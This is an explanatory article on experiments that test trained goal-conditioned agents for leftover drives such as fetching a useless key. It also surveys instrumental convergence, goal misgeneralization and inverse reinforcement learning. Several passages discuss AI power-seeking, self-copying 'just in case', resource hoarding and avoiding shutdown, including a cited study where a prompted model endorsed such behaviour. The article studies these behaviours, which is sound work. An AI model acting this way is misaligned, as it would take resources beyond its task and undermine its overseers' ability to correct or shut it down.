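# Testing trained agents for leftover drives with goals that make resources useless or costly

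## Background: agents that take goals, and means that serve most of them

Agents that learn to reach many different goals tend to pick up a few behaviours that help with most of them, such as gathering resources, exploring and keeping options open. Researchers can test whether such a behaviour has become a drive of its own by giving the agent a goal that makes the behaviour useless or costly and watching whether it continues. For example, an agent might be trained only in a maze where every goal lies behind a locked door and only the key opens it. The experimenter then gives it a new goal in the same maze, on the near side of the door and a short walk from the start. An agent that had developed a drive to get the key would still fetch it, even though it no longer needs to open the door.

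Training may have left this agent with a residual drive, a tendency to collect keys that persists when the current goal gives no reason for it. Or the agent may have picked up the key for another reason. The key may have been on its way, or the agent may have mistaken the unfamiliar goal for an old one and headed for the door. This case is invented, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one, in which a language model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The researchers had prompted that model and had not trained it on keys.

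### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, s, and takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward, r. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent gets a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish). Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

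Discounting lowers an agent's return when it takes a detour. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns any reward, γ is 0.95, and the near square is ten steps away. Going straight there yields 0.95^10, about 0.60. If fetching the key adds six steps, the return falls to 0.95^16, about 0.44. The detour reduces the return by roughly a quarter, even though taking the key carries no penalty. If γ were 1 and there were no penalty per step, the detour would not affect the return.

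To act well, an agent needs some estimate of what comes later. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. When the goal lies behind the door, a square next to the key has a high value, even though the square itself gives no reward. Actor-critic algorithms, a common family, learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes the critic as estimating the value function for the actor and supplying, at each step, the critique that updates the policy. In the standard arrangement, only the actor chooses actions, and the critic is not used after training.

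### Agents that take a goal as an input

With a single fixed reward, an agent learns a single job. A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal g as a further input next to the state, so that one network can pursue many goals. Its policy is π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. The reward depends on the goal as well. In the notation of Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, it is R(s, g), and training maximizes the expected discounted return over goals drawn at random from a set:

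E_g [ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, g) ]

Some researchers define a goal as a state to reach. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), for instance, makes the reward for an action proportional to the probability of reaching the goal state at the next step. Matthews and colleagues count any reward function as a goal. Their definition is more useful for testing drives because it includes goals such as "reach the exit while carrying as few keys as possible."

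The test bed combines Craftax, a game of exploring and crafting that generates a new world for every episode, with a list of 512 goals. Some goals take a few steps ("collect 1 wood", "stand next to a tree"), while "craft a diamond pickaxe" takes a long series of preparatory steps. Many of the goals exclude one another. An agent has to gather wood early on to craft the pickaxe, but it doesn't need to gather any to stand next to a tree. Because the policy takes the goal g as an input, the agent can in principle gather resources for one goal and not for another.

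A goal-conditioned agent uses the same network for every goal, and most training methods deliberately reuse experience across goals. This works because the goal doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action. An agent that passes the dentist on its way to the supermarket can also learn from that walk how to reach the dentist. The most common method, hindsight experience replay, relabels experience from a run with a goal that the agent happened to reach later in that run. Matthews and colleagues use each step of experience to update the agent on all 512 goals at once. An agent that learns in this way how to get wood under one goal can use that knowledge under the others.

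Training goals are the ones an agent practises on, and a held-out goal is one it receives only at test. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training targets lay in one quadrant of the workspace, with both coordinates between 0 and r, while at test both coordinates could be anywhere between −r and r. Both learning methods compared did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace. Such a drop makes it harder to test for drives, because an agent that handles a new goal badly will wander and pick things up, which can be mistaken for a drive to gather resources.

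A held-out goal must also be in a format the agent can interpret. Coordinates work, unlike arbitrary labels, because a new pair of numbers has a known relation to the old ones. One of the networks that Matthews and colleagues built outputs estimates for every goal on a list instead of taking a goal as input. The agent uses the estimates for its current goal, so it has none to use for a goal outside the list.

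### Final goals, instrumental goals and the convergence thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For the maze agent in training, reaching the square behind the door is the final goal and getting the key is an instrumental one. The idea that some instrumental goals turn up under almost any final goal owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that acquiring resources is one of them. His running example is a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that the robot would benefit from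 money for chess books and tutors. The robot will therefore develop subgoals of acquiring more computing power and money. The general reason, which Omohundro gave in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and free energy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his formulation, attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to realize its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point to a formal version by Alexander Turner and colleagues,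 in which a state's "power" is its average value over a wide range of reward functions.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. Filing taxes serves most of the goals that people in modern societies have, but nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns. People also stop filing when they no longer have to. Someone who moved to a country without income tax and kept filing returns every year would have something closer to a residual drive. "Residual drive" is a narrower term than Omohundro's "drive", which follows from the goals the agent has. A residual drive is what remains when the agent's current goal no longer calls for the behaviour.

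Bostrom is explicit that an agent's instrumental reasons disappear when the goals that supply them do. He sees no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that are useless to it, and he notes that in the standard formal models, information that will never affect a decision has zero value. An agent that would have to give up a lot to acquire resources may often decide they aren't worth it. But he also shows that a modest-looking goal can easily give an agent a reason to use more resources. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use them to check and recheck that there really are 32, as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. An experimenter who wants a goal for which keys are useless has to rule out uses like this checking.

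Philosophers dispute how strong the instrumental convergence thesis is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that some things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things, and argues that the leading defences do not show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the thesis but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Little of this dispute affects the maze test. A test for leftover drives needs only the premise that the agent did better with the resource than without it under most of its training goals, and an experimenter can check that directly by taking the resource away.

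### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its skill but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck, runs into hazards or does nothing sensible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Their formal definition requires that the reward in the new situation be low, and that the behaviour fit an agent pursuing some goal better than a mechanism that optimizes nothing. On a small grid, they could compute both fits.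 The probability of being goal-directed was above 0.999 for a policy that reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when the starting point moved.

An agent that pursues the wrong thing can still be quite predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects, a choice that training had not prepared them for. A single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

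In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin but kept the reward rule the same. With a goal-conditioned agent, they can instead keep the maze the same and change the agent's goal. Either experiment can show an agent pursuing the wrong object, but only the goal-conditioned agent is explicitly told that its task has changed.

CoinRun also suggests that an agent's critic can be a poor guide to the agent's values. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output. It gave the highest values to states in which the agent stood against the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, and kept moving right, away from the states its critic rated highest. If a critic assigns a high value to holding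 keys, that is therefore weak evidence that the actor will go out of its way to get them.

Watching the actor only under the training goals is not enough either. In the maze where every goal lies behind the door, one agent might maximize the return for its current goal and fetch the key because the door is locked. Another might act as if picking up the key also earned a small bonus. For both agents, the best course is to take the shortest way to the key and then the shortest way through the door to the goal. They earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either agent during training.

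Langosco and colleagues relate this to a known difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that the same behaviour can be optimal under two or more reward functions that would require different behaviour elsewhere. Ngo and colleagues mention a strict definition under which something counts as a network's goal only if the network pursues it even when it is not instrumentally useful. In the maze agent's training, keys were always useful. Even years of faultless key-fetching would fit both an agent that values keys and one that only knows how to use them, so an experimenter needs some other way to tell which one training has produced.

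## What a leftover drive would be, and why training might produce one

In the simplest model of a leftover drive, the agent acts as if it earned a small bonus, b, for each key it picks up, on top of the reward for its current goal. The bonus is the same whatever the goal is. The model describes only what the agent would do, including in situations that never came up in training. It doesn't require the network to store b or feel an urge.

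In the maze with the near goal, fetching the key makes the walk sixteen steps long instead of ten. Suppose the agent reaches the key at step eight. With the same reward and discounting as before, this agent does better by its own standard to take the detour when

0.95^16 + 0.95^8 · b > 0.95^10

The inequality holds for any b above about 0.24, so an agent with a b of 0.3 fetches the useless key and an agent with a b of 0.1 does not. If the experimenter charges a fee for picking up the key, the agent with a b of 0.3 stops fetching it once the fee exceeds about 0.06.

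An agent with a residual drive keeps gathering resources when it gains nothing by doing so, but stops when the sacrifice is large enough. It values having a key, not any particular way of getting one. If a wall blocks the usual corridor, the agent should look for another route, provided it has the skill to find one.

Skill at gathering keys is poor evidence of a drive, because an agent with only a shared competence can be just as good at getting them, even though its b is zero. This also weakens one reason to expect training to favour agents that want keys for their own sake, which is that they would be better at getting them. *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital, argues against a general form of this idea on the grounds that any competent agent routinely does one thing on the way to another without spoiling a later step.

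A habit is harder to tell from a drive, because it too can outlast its usefulness. The difference is that a familiar cue triggers a habit whatever the outcome is now worth, which is how psychologists tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. The three kinds of agent should respond differently to changes in the maze:

| Change to the maze | Shared competence | Habit | Residual drive |
|---|---|---|---|
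| The goal is near and the key is a detour | Leaves the key | Fetches it if the surroundings look familiar | Fetches it if b is large enough |
| The key also carries a large fee | Leaves the key | Fetches it until further training weakens the habit | Leaves the key |
| The goal is near, a wall blocks the usual way to the key, and a short new way is open | Leaves the key | Walks to the wall and stalls | Takes the new way if b is large enough |

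The last row is less informative when the cue is the sight of the key itself, because a network that steers towards any visible key will also get round a wall. It would be stronger evidence if the agent obtained keys by a method it had learned for something else, such as trading wood for them.

### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alexander Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued in 2024 that AI agents might prefer power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for seeking it. People will want agents that complete tasks autonomously and reliably, so training will reinforce and generalize whatever behaviour does that. Many tasks involve gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. Turner thinks there is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits, which he calls "subshards", steer the AI toward gaining power for itself and not just for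 the user's benefit, and therefore a decent chance that the AI will seek power for itself when it can.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. The earlier ones concern only what the agent does, and an agent that gathers power only for the task does the same things. Turner acknowledges that reinforcing the actions might reinforce either motive. His premises therefore explain how a drive could survive training but not how often one would, and the "decent chance" is his own judgement.

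Turner also describes a weak and a strong form that such a drive might take. In the weak form, an AI that reserves computing power for experiments takes a little more than it needs each time. No single decision would look suspicious, and Turner compares the pattern to a statistical bias. In the strong form, the AI copies itself to other machines "just in case" something happens to the original. An experimenter is more likely to see the weak form in a laboratory test, and can detect it only by comparing many runs with a base rate.

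Turner makes two predictions, which he admits are vague. He expects agentic systems to be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also expects them to seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't seem part of any larger plan for gaining power.

### gwern's objection

In a comment on TurnTrout's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern saw no difference between intrinsic drives and ordinary instrumental ones. A general agent has to handle many different tasks for many users and can't foresee what each will require, so it should keep some savings and buy some spare computing power even when it can't name a use for them. People buy insurance for the same reason, and programmers add checks to new code that usually catch nothing. An agent that took no such precautions would fail whenever the hardware broke or a price was higher than expected. On this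 view, a good agent buys capacity without a stated purpose, and calling that behavior a drive doesn't help explain it.

gwern also argues that the distinction breaks down inside the agent. Suppose some circuits do "want" power for its own sake, and these circuits are what carry out the agent's sensible precautions. Any agent must at some level stop deliberating and act. A muscle contracts when a nerve tells it to, without working out what the movement is for, and yet the movement still serves a purpose. If every part of a network had to have instrumental reasons of its own, the regress would run down to single artificial neurons.

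Another reader put the point about circuits to Turner, who, by that reader's paraphrase, answered that gwern had it backwards. He said the intrinsic desire for power belongs to the whole agent, not to the circuits, which are only pieces of an algorithm. He also said the circuits produce power-seeking without any broader plan that calls for it. gwern replied that the answer was impossible to follow without rereading many of Turner's posts, and didn't pursue it further.

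The answer works against the muscle analogy, because a muscle moves on instruction and the circuits Turner has in mind would act without one. It is weaker against the insurance argument, because an agent can follow a rule of always keeping a reserve without planning each time.

Turner's predictions can't settle the matter, because gwern expects both of them on the ordinary account and thinks both have already come true. Experiments on steering have the same limitation. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested language models on 76 written scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying oneself. When a short added instruction told one model to keep control of the resources needed for the task, it proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of its valid answers. An instruction that ruled out the behaviour reduced the figure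 to 2.82%. The model was easy to steer in both directions, but an agent that simply follows instructions well would produce the same numbers. Turner's prediction compares power with other goals, and the experiment included no other goals.

The two accounts predict different behavior when the agent has good reason to know that a reserve will never be of use. gwern's prudent agent saves because it might need the savings. An experimenter can rule this out with a maze where the goal never changes, the episode ends at the goal, and no key carries over to the next episode. The agent must also have had enough experience with these rules to act on them. The experimenter could then vary the chance that the goal will move behind the door during the episode. An agent that fetches keys as insurance should fetch fewer as this chance falls. When the chance is zero and fetching a key lowers the agent's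 reward at all, it should fetch none, while Turner's agent would still fetch some.

gwern could reply that a fixed rule of always taking the key is cheap and works well on average, so it is still part of a good policy. That may be true, but such an agent gathers whether or not gathering helps, and this is all that "residual drive" means here. Finding a circuit that becomes active near keys under every goal would not help to decide between the two accounts, since both need some component that simply acts.

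### Why an agent would learn a stand-in for its goal

Training can teach an agent to pursue a proxy for its goal, partly because the proxy comes up more often than the goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest this explanation for an agent that was rewarded for opening chests but kept collecting keys after chests had become scarce. Keys were a less sparse target than chests, and collecting them was associated with opening chests during training.

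The arithmetic of actor-critic learning shows how a key can attract reinforcement of its own. At each step, the update depends on how much better things turned out than the critic expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose that, midway through training, the critic assigns a value of 0.3 to the squares near the key and 0.5 to holding the key. Picking up the key earns no reward, but δ is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.175. The update makes the preceding actions more likely, even if the agent then gets lost and never reaches its goal. δ shrinks as the critic learns to predict the pickup, but by then the agent has had a lot of practice at fetching keys. The key-fetching behaviour therefore gets strengthened more often than the agent succeeds, though this doesn't imply that the agent values keys under other goals.

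A proxy can also make an agent better at its real task. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguished the reward used to train an agent from its "fitness", the measure the designer cares about. They searched for the reward function that gave a particular agent the highest fitness. In one experiment, a simulated bird lived on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when standing on the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

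A bird that earned reward only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function the search found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place. With that reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. The bird that earned reward only for eating failed because it planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. The reward for novelty made up for this flaw by making the bird move systematically through the corridors.

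In another experiment, food lay inside closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. The best reward functions gave a hungry agent more reward when a box was half-open than when it was closed. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The agent spent that time running between the boxes and opening them, so it was ready when food appeared. Under some other reward functions, the agent kept the boxes open even more of the time but often failed to eat.

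The researchers used a search to choose these agents' rewards, whereas ordinary training keeps the reward function fixed and changes the policy. Still, the results show that valuing a means can improve a limited agent's performance, so a process that selects for performance won't necessarily remove that value. The advantage depends on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that for an agent that fully understands how the world works, rewarding only the final goal does strictly better. By that reasoning, a leftover drive is more likely in agents with little memory or a poor model of their surroundings.

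### Empowerment as an intrinsic motive

Exploration and keeping options open may also come from a motive that has nothing to do with any particular resource. Researchers call a common measure of options *empowerment*. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's next actions could carry about the state it ends up in:

empowerment = max I(z; s′)

Here z is a sequence of actions, s′ is the state that follows, I is their mutual information, and the maximum is over ways of choosing z. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight squares has three bits of empowerment. If a key opens a door to eight more squares, getting the key raises this to four bits. An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore fetch the key even if it had no goal behind the door.

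Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that such a motive follows from reducing uncertainty. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective for the gap between its current policy and the best one. They show that this term also appears in a formula for approximate empowerment, which rises as the gap closes. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both yield the same short-term reward. An agent that looks only at reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more options.

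The derivation supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. Closing the gap raises the approximate empowerment to the true value for the agent's current state, but that alone doesn't move the agent to states with high empowerment. For that step, the paper relies on the instrumental argument that maximizing reward often requires reaching states with more control. The proof also assumes unlimited computing power, and in the limit the agent performs as well as the reward-optimal policy. Such an agent would leave a useless key alone if fetching it reduced its reward at all. The argument is more relevant to agents that are still learning, because an unexplored room may contain something of value to them.

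### Pressure in the other direction

Training on varied goals should work against a fixed drive. An agent that always fetches the key loses about 0.16 of its return in each near-goal episode. When one training episode in ten has such a goal, the average loss is 0.016 per episode, and the agent can avoid it by checking its goal input first. The critic should also discourage the drive, because picking up the key under the near goal doesn't bring the agent closer to a reward. When only one episode in a thousand has such a goal, the average loss falls to 0.00016, which ordinary training noise can easily hide.

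The layout of the training levels also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a mouse that needs keys to collect chests, and compares its true goal, which rewards only chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In many levels, a mouse pursuing the proxy would pick up keys somewhat too early but still collect the chests, so it would lose little reward. Other levels contain so many keys that pursuing the proxy causes long detours and delays the chests, and only these levels give training much to correct.

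Even then, training corrects only what the agent does. Suppose every useless key in training requires the six-step detour. An agent with a b of 0.1 never takes the detour, so it loses nothing and training does not reduce b. If the experimenter then tests the same agent with a key that adds only two steps, it fetches the key. Training goals that penalize fetching useless keys therefore limit how strong a drive can be but do not bring it to zero. An agent may also learn to leave keys alone only under goals similar to those where fetching them was penalized, and fetch them again under a held-out goal.

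### When a small value on a means matters

Whether a small b does harm depends on the environment. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed an example in which slightly mistaking a means for an end leads to the worst possible outcome. The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental state, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

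With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on needs 17 steps for an average round trip, fifteen in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per trip, or about 1.12 per step. Suppose the agent instead has a faulty reward function that gives b for each step in the instrumental state instead of −1. By this measure, moving on yields (20 + b)/17 per step and staying put yields b. Staying put yields more once b exceeds 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward at the terminal goal. The agent then never collects the 20 again, and its true reward is −1 at every step. If ε is 1/1000, a b of just over 0.02 is enough.

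Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally as mixing value into reward. The faulty reward function is (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value function and β is the share given to value. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a β of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state permanently. They prove that in the three-state example, any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that is only useful for reaching them.

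Such mistakes can arise when a reward function is learned from human choices, because people prefer situations that promise good things later. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. That fault was in the reward function, whereas a residual drive would be a fault in the agent's policy and could exist even if the agent was trained on a correct reward. But the same arithmetic applies if the agent acts as if it earned b for each key.

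For example, an agent with a b of 0.2 walks past a single useless key in the maze, because the detour would require a b of 0.24. But if the key reappears in the same place every four steps and the episode has no time limit, the agent never reaches the goal, because going to the key and staying there is worth about 0.72 to it and walking to the goal is worth only 0.60.

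## How a worthless resource separates a drive from a skill

In a maze where every goal lies behind a locked door, an agent fetches the key whether or not it has a drive to do so. Let λ stand for the size of the drive, which was b in the earlier examples, and let b stand for how much the key helps under the current goal. Suppose the agent reaches the key at step eight and the goal at step twenty. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.95, fetching the key and going through the door is worth 0.95^20 + 0.95^8 · λ, or about 0.36 + 0.66λ. Without the key the agent earns nothing, so it will fetch the key for any λ above about −0.54. Its training record is therefore consistent with even a mild aversion to keys.

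### What training behaviour leaves open

Inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning, and it runs into this problem constantly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it a precise form. An environment E consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states and a discount factor, but no reward. The experimenter watches an agent follow an optimal policy π in E and can work out every reward function R that would explain it:

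K(E, π) = { R : π is optimal in E under R }

This set always has more than one member, for two reasons. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change what the agent does in any environment. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environment the experimenter used, as in the locked-door maze, but would produce different behaviour in another.

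Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward and happen to lie on a shortest path to x. New mazes can distinguish these explanations. In one of them, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value to the agent and gives some idea of how much.

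*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a similar set for agents that have finished training. This *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state it visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end of the level.

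A goal-conditioned agent's network receives the current goal as input, so the state has to include that goal. Standing next to the key with the near goal is then a new state, even if the agent has stood on that square thousands of times with other goals. Training doesn't constrain the rewards in this new state, so the reward functions compatible with training include some under which the agent ignores a useless key and others under which it goes out of its way to get one.

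Krakovna and Kramar also ask which kind of goal is more common in the set. They consider an agent in a new situation that can either shut down or carry on, where it can reach n states that it can keep revisiting. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those n states gives a goal that favours carrying on, as long as the agent discounts the future only slightly. There are n such swaps, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. To predict how a trained agent will behave, they assume that it learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the set. The second assumption is doubtful for keys, because training tends to favour proxies that are easy to learn. Finding out how often a drive appears therefore requires testing agents as well as counting the compatible goals.

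Noise in the agent's choices helps a little, because the frequency of each choice shows how close the options are in value. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one environment still leaves the reward undetermined by one free number for every state, even when the experimenter knows exactly how noisy the agent is. They describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The same distinction separates a drive from a skill, since an agent with a drive gets reward from the key at once, while an agent with only the skill values the key for what comes later. Two sufficiently different environments, or the same environment with two discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

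An agent's beliefs add a further ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents whose objective is known but whose internal model of the world is not. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments perfectly, but two different causal models fit everything it has observed. For patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the average outcomes of the two treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned.

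The same confusion can arise in the maze. An agent might have learned either that the door opens only with a key or that a goal gives reward only to an agent holding the key. Both beliefs fit the training episodes. An agent with the second belief would fetch the key when given the near goal, even though its λ is zero.

### Narrowing the range with new tests

Amin and Singh describe a way to measure how much an agent values each state using a small number of well-chosen environments, provided the experimenter can set the rules of movement at will. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent's choice flips. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε,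 where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

An experimenter can search for λ in the same way. The experimenter gives the agent a goal for which the key is useless, places the key on the agent's path but leaves a way round it, and sets a penalty for picking it up. If a perfectly consistent agent takes the key at a penalty of 0.5, its λ is above 0.5. If it avoids the key, the experimenter next tries 0.25. If λ is between 0 and 1, ten such choices locate it to within 0.001.

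Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter, who can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards stayed above 5 however they chose the maze. After 25 mazes, each picked to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error was 0.27. Random mazes left an error of at least 0.97. This is a reason to choose each fee in the key test based on the earlier results.

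These experiments hold the agent's reward fixed, whereas a test with a held-out goal changes the part of the reward that comes from the goal. The inference from such a test therefore also assumes that the drive carries over from the training goals to the new one. An agent could have a drive that appears only under goals similar to the training goals, and a test with a very different goal would not detect it.

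The theory also assumes an agent that acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, and small networks trained in mazes also make many mistakes. A single choice by an inconsistent agent proves little, so the experimenter has to measure how often the agent makes each choice.

### A simple model of the choice

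The following model is an illustration, and real networks need not obey it. An agent can take a resource or leave it. The log-odds of taking it, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of taking it divided by the probability of leaving it, are

log-odds = β(b + λ − c)

Here b is the resource's benefit under the current goal, c is its cost, λ is the drive and β is how consistently the agent picks the better option. b, c and λ are in units of return. When β is zero, the agent picks either option with equal probability, and when β is very large, it almost always picks the better one. This is the two-option case of a standard rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected return after taking it. The rule is usually called Boltzmann rationality, as in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential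 Discounting* (2024).

With β = 4, an agent with a drive of 0.3 and an agent with none take the resource at these rates:

| Benefit b | Cost c | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 77% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 23% | 8% |

The top row shows training, where the two agents differ by just over one percentage point. Telling them apart there would take about 1,200 episodes from each agent, by the usual standard of a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Under the goal with no benefit and no cost, about 50 episodes each would be enough. Even with unlimited data from training, a tester could not tell why the agents differ, because an agent with no drive and a β of 5.2 also takes the resource 99.5% of the time.

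A single test with a worthless resource has a milder form of the same problem. Three quite different agents take it 77% of the time when it is free:

| Agent | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, λ = 0.6 | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| β = 4, λ = 0.3 | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| β = 10, λ = 0.12 | 77% | 14% | 1% |

When the resource is free and useless, the log-odds equal β times λ, so a single rate determines only their product. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows the same ambiguity with a mouse that heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best-fitting β is 0.69. If those values are doubled to 2 and −2, the best-fitting β is half as large and the predictions are identical. Adding a cost of known size removes the ambiguity, because the agent's response to the cost shows how large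 β is.

### Cost curves and the price of indifference

With a useless resource, the model's log-odds of taking it fall in a straight line as the cost rises. The line has a slope of −β and crosses zero at c = λ. At that cost the agent is equally likely to take the resource or leave it, so λ measures the drive in units of reward. Two costs are enough for a rough estimate of β and λ. An agent that takes the resource 77% of the time when it is free and 23% of the time at a cost of 0.6 has log-odds of 1.2 and −1.2. The slope is −2.4/0.6, so β is 4 and λ is 1.2/4, or 0.3. Testing a third cost helps check whether the line is straight.

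Economists use the same method to find out what people would pay for things. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, writes the value of a journey as a cost coefficient multiplied by the sum of the fare, the traveller's valuation of the travel time in money, and so on. Rewriting an ordinary choice model this way doesn't change its predictions, but lets one read the valuations directly. Helveston (2022), in *logitr*, notes that these valuations don't depend on how noisy the choices are, so researchers can compare them between data sets. For the same reason, an experimenter can compare the indifference points of a careful network and an erratic one, but not their raw pickup rates.

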